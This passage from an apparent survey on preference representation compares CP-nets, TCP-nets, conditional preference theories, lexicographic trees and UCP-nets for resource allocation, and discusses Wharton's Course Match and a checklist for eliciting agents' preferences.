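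The same volunteer said that films by Hitchcock and two other directors are much better with Grace Kelly, and that thrillers are much better with Cary Grant or Sean Connery. Under the strong reading, these statements contradicted each other, because one ranked *To Catch a Thief* above *North by Northwest* and the other ranked it below. Under the ceteris paribus reading, they don't, because a film with Kelly but not Grant and a film with Grant but not Kelly are an open pair. The contradiction also depended on a mistake in the researchers' data, which listed James Stewart instead of Cary Grant as the star of *To Catch a Thief*.

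There is less evidence on whether people choose lexicographically. Pommeranz, Broekens and colleagues (2008) had 32 participants order holidays using several ways of entering preferences, and fed the results into a lexicographic algorithm. Rating each property in the traditional way produced one of the orderings closest to the participants' own, and the participants seemed to like that method best. But the experiment used the same algorithm throughout, so it doesn't show that a lexicographic order fits people's preferences better than a sum of values. Fargier, Gimenez and Mengin have learned lexicographic preference trees from past choices, including real data from a product configurator.

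These studies give an allocator little reason to trust a completed order without checking it. People's networks left most pairs undecided and were often wrong about the rest. The samples are too small to show whether the problem is CP-nets themselves or the way the researchers collected them.

### Richer languages

Several languages let an agent state trade-offs that a CP-net leaves open. The agent has to specify more to use them, and some make contradictions more likely.

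Brafman, Domshlak and Shimony's TCP-nets add statements about importance to CP-nets. An importance arrow from X to Y applies to bundles that differ only in X and Y, and ranks the bundle with the better value of X higher. As Ζήτης explains, a second kind of link has no fixed direction, and which of the two variables matters more depends on the values of other variables.

The three-variable dinner shows why the second kind is useful. The two set menus both have vegetable soup and differ only in the main course and the wine, so an importance arrow from main course to wine puts the meat menu first. A diner who prefers the fish menu can't just reverse the arrow, because that would also rank fish with fish soup and white wine above meat with fish soup and red wine, and the diner's tables imply the opposite. Instead, the diner has to make the wine more important than the main course only for dinners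 with vegetable soup.

For the houses and cars, a TCP-net is no better than a lexicographic order. An importance arrow from house to car ranks the bundle with the better house first in all nine open pairs, including the four where the agent prefers the bundle with the better car. With only two types of goods, there is no third variable that could make the arrow conditional.

Conditional preference theories, developed by Nic Wilson, allow more precise statements. Each has the form "given u, x is better than x', whatever the values of W", where W is a set of variables and all the variables not mentioned stay equal. If W is empty, the statement works like a row of a CP-net. If W contains all the other variables, the statement can express the preference of a diner who would choose any fish meal over any meat meal, an example da Silva Neves and Kaci use to criticise CP-nets.

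The agent with the houses and cars could state that k1 is better than k3 whatever the house. This settles three of the nine open pairs, ranking two correctly and breaking the tie in the third. With such statements, an acyclic dependency graph no longer guarantees consistency. If the agent also stated that h1 is better than h3 whatever the car, the two statements would rank h1 with k3 and h3 with k1 in opposite orders.

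Lexicographic preference trees can change the importance order from branch to branch, but every bundle with the best value of the first variable still comes before all the others. The agent's three best bundles are h1 with k1, h2 with k1, and h1 with k2. These don't all share a house or a car, so no tree that compares one type at a time can produce the agent's order. With two yes/no variables, such trees produce the same 16 orders as acyclic CP-nets. A tree that compares both types at the same node can produce the agent's order, but the agent then has to rank all the pairs.

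UCP-nets attach a number to each value in each row, so the six numbers for houses and cars reproduce the agent's preferences exactly, including the tie. These numbers are hard to get. Boutilier and colleagues note that some engineering design tools require users to supply weights, but doubt that typical users can provide much more than rankings of a few options.

A UCP-net also needs many more numbers when types depend on each other. Ten topics and ten dates need 20 numbers if the student ranks them independently. If the ranking of dates depends on the topic, they need 10 + 10×10 = 110, which is more than giving each of the 100 bundles its own number. With this kind of dependence, a UCP-net is compact only if there are more types. For example, five types of ten items, where each type after the first depends on the one before it, need 410 numbers for 100,000 bundles.

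### What a course allocation system asks for

The Wharton School of the University of Pennsylvania introduced Course Match in 2013 to assign courses to its MBA students. Course Match uses numbers instead of preference tables. Students give each course a value from 0 to 100, and can add a bonus or penalty for taking two particular courses together. The value of a schedule is the sum of these numbers.

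This language suits the problem because students take several courses. With in/out variables, a CP-net would capture almost nothing about the preferences of a student who wants as many good courses as possible, and conditional importance networks would need many statements to settle the trade-offs. The numbers make any two schedules comparable, and the adjustments can reflect that two courses go well together or cover the same material. Adjustments for pairs can also express the eight orders that no acyclic CP-net allows. For example, a diner could give a bonus to meat with red wine and to fish with white.

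However, adjustments for pairs can't express everything that a CP-net can. Take the agent who wants a red shirt if the jacket and trousers match and a white one if they differ. Let D be the value of the red shirt minus that of the white one, including any adjustments. With adjustments for pairs only, D is a constant plus one number for the jacket and one for the trousers. This means that

D(black, black) + D(white, white) = D(black, white) + D(white, black),

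where each bracket gives the colours of the jacket and the trousers. The agent's preferences make the left side positive and the right side negative, which is impossible. A CP-net needs only four rows for the shirt, while a system like Course Match would also need adjustments for groups of three.

The larger difference is that students who score courses have to know how much more they value one than another. If a student gives one course 80 and another 60, the gap determines whether a third course can make up for the difference. Students don't specify such gaps in a CP-net, so it cannot settle these trade-offs. *Active Buyer's Guide*, an online service for choosing products, used an approach between these two. According to Boutilier and colleagues, it asked users for unconditional rankings of each feature and some roughly numerical information.

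### A checklist for the allocator

Before using the order, the allocator can check the tables with a few questions:

1. What are your best and second-best bundles? If they differ in more than one variable, no acyclic network on these variables fits the agent.
2. Which of these two bundles do you prefer? The allocator asks this about 20 or so pairs that the tables already rank, choosing pairs that differ in several variables. An agent whose choices had nothing to do with the tables would match 15 or more of 20 only about 2 per cent of the time. An accurate network should do much better than that.
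3. Would you give the same answers again? Repeating some of the questions shows how many mismatches could be slips.

The allocator then needs to settle only the open pairs that can affect the result, which depend on the procedure:

| Procedure | Open pairs that matter | Question for the agent |
|---|---|---|
| Agents take turns and can combine the remaining items freely | None | None |
| Only certain combinations are available | Available bundles that no other available bundle dominates | "Which of these would you take?" |
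| Agents exchange goods they own | The agent's current bundle and the one it would receive | "Would you give up h2 and k1 for h1 and k3?" |
| Doctors apply to hospitals | Two applicants competing for the same post | "Which of these two would you hire?" |
| The allocator adds up ranks or points | Pairs whose reversal would change the allocation | "Which of these two bundles do you prefer?" |
| Agents receive lotteries | Pairs that decide whether one lottery is better than another | "Would you rather have an even chance of the best or worst bundle, or of the two mixed ones?" |

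For ranks or points, the allocator can run the procedure with the pair in each order and ask the agent only if the results differ. For lotteries, the allocator has to ask about the lotteries themselves, because even a complete ranking of the bundles doesn't show how much risk the agent will accept. In an exchange, the allocator should ask before carrying out the trade, though an agent who can predict the effect of its answer may not answer honestly.
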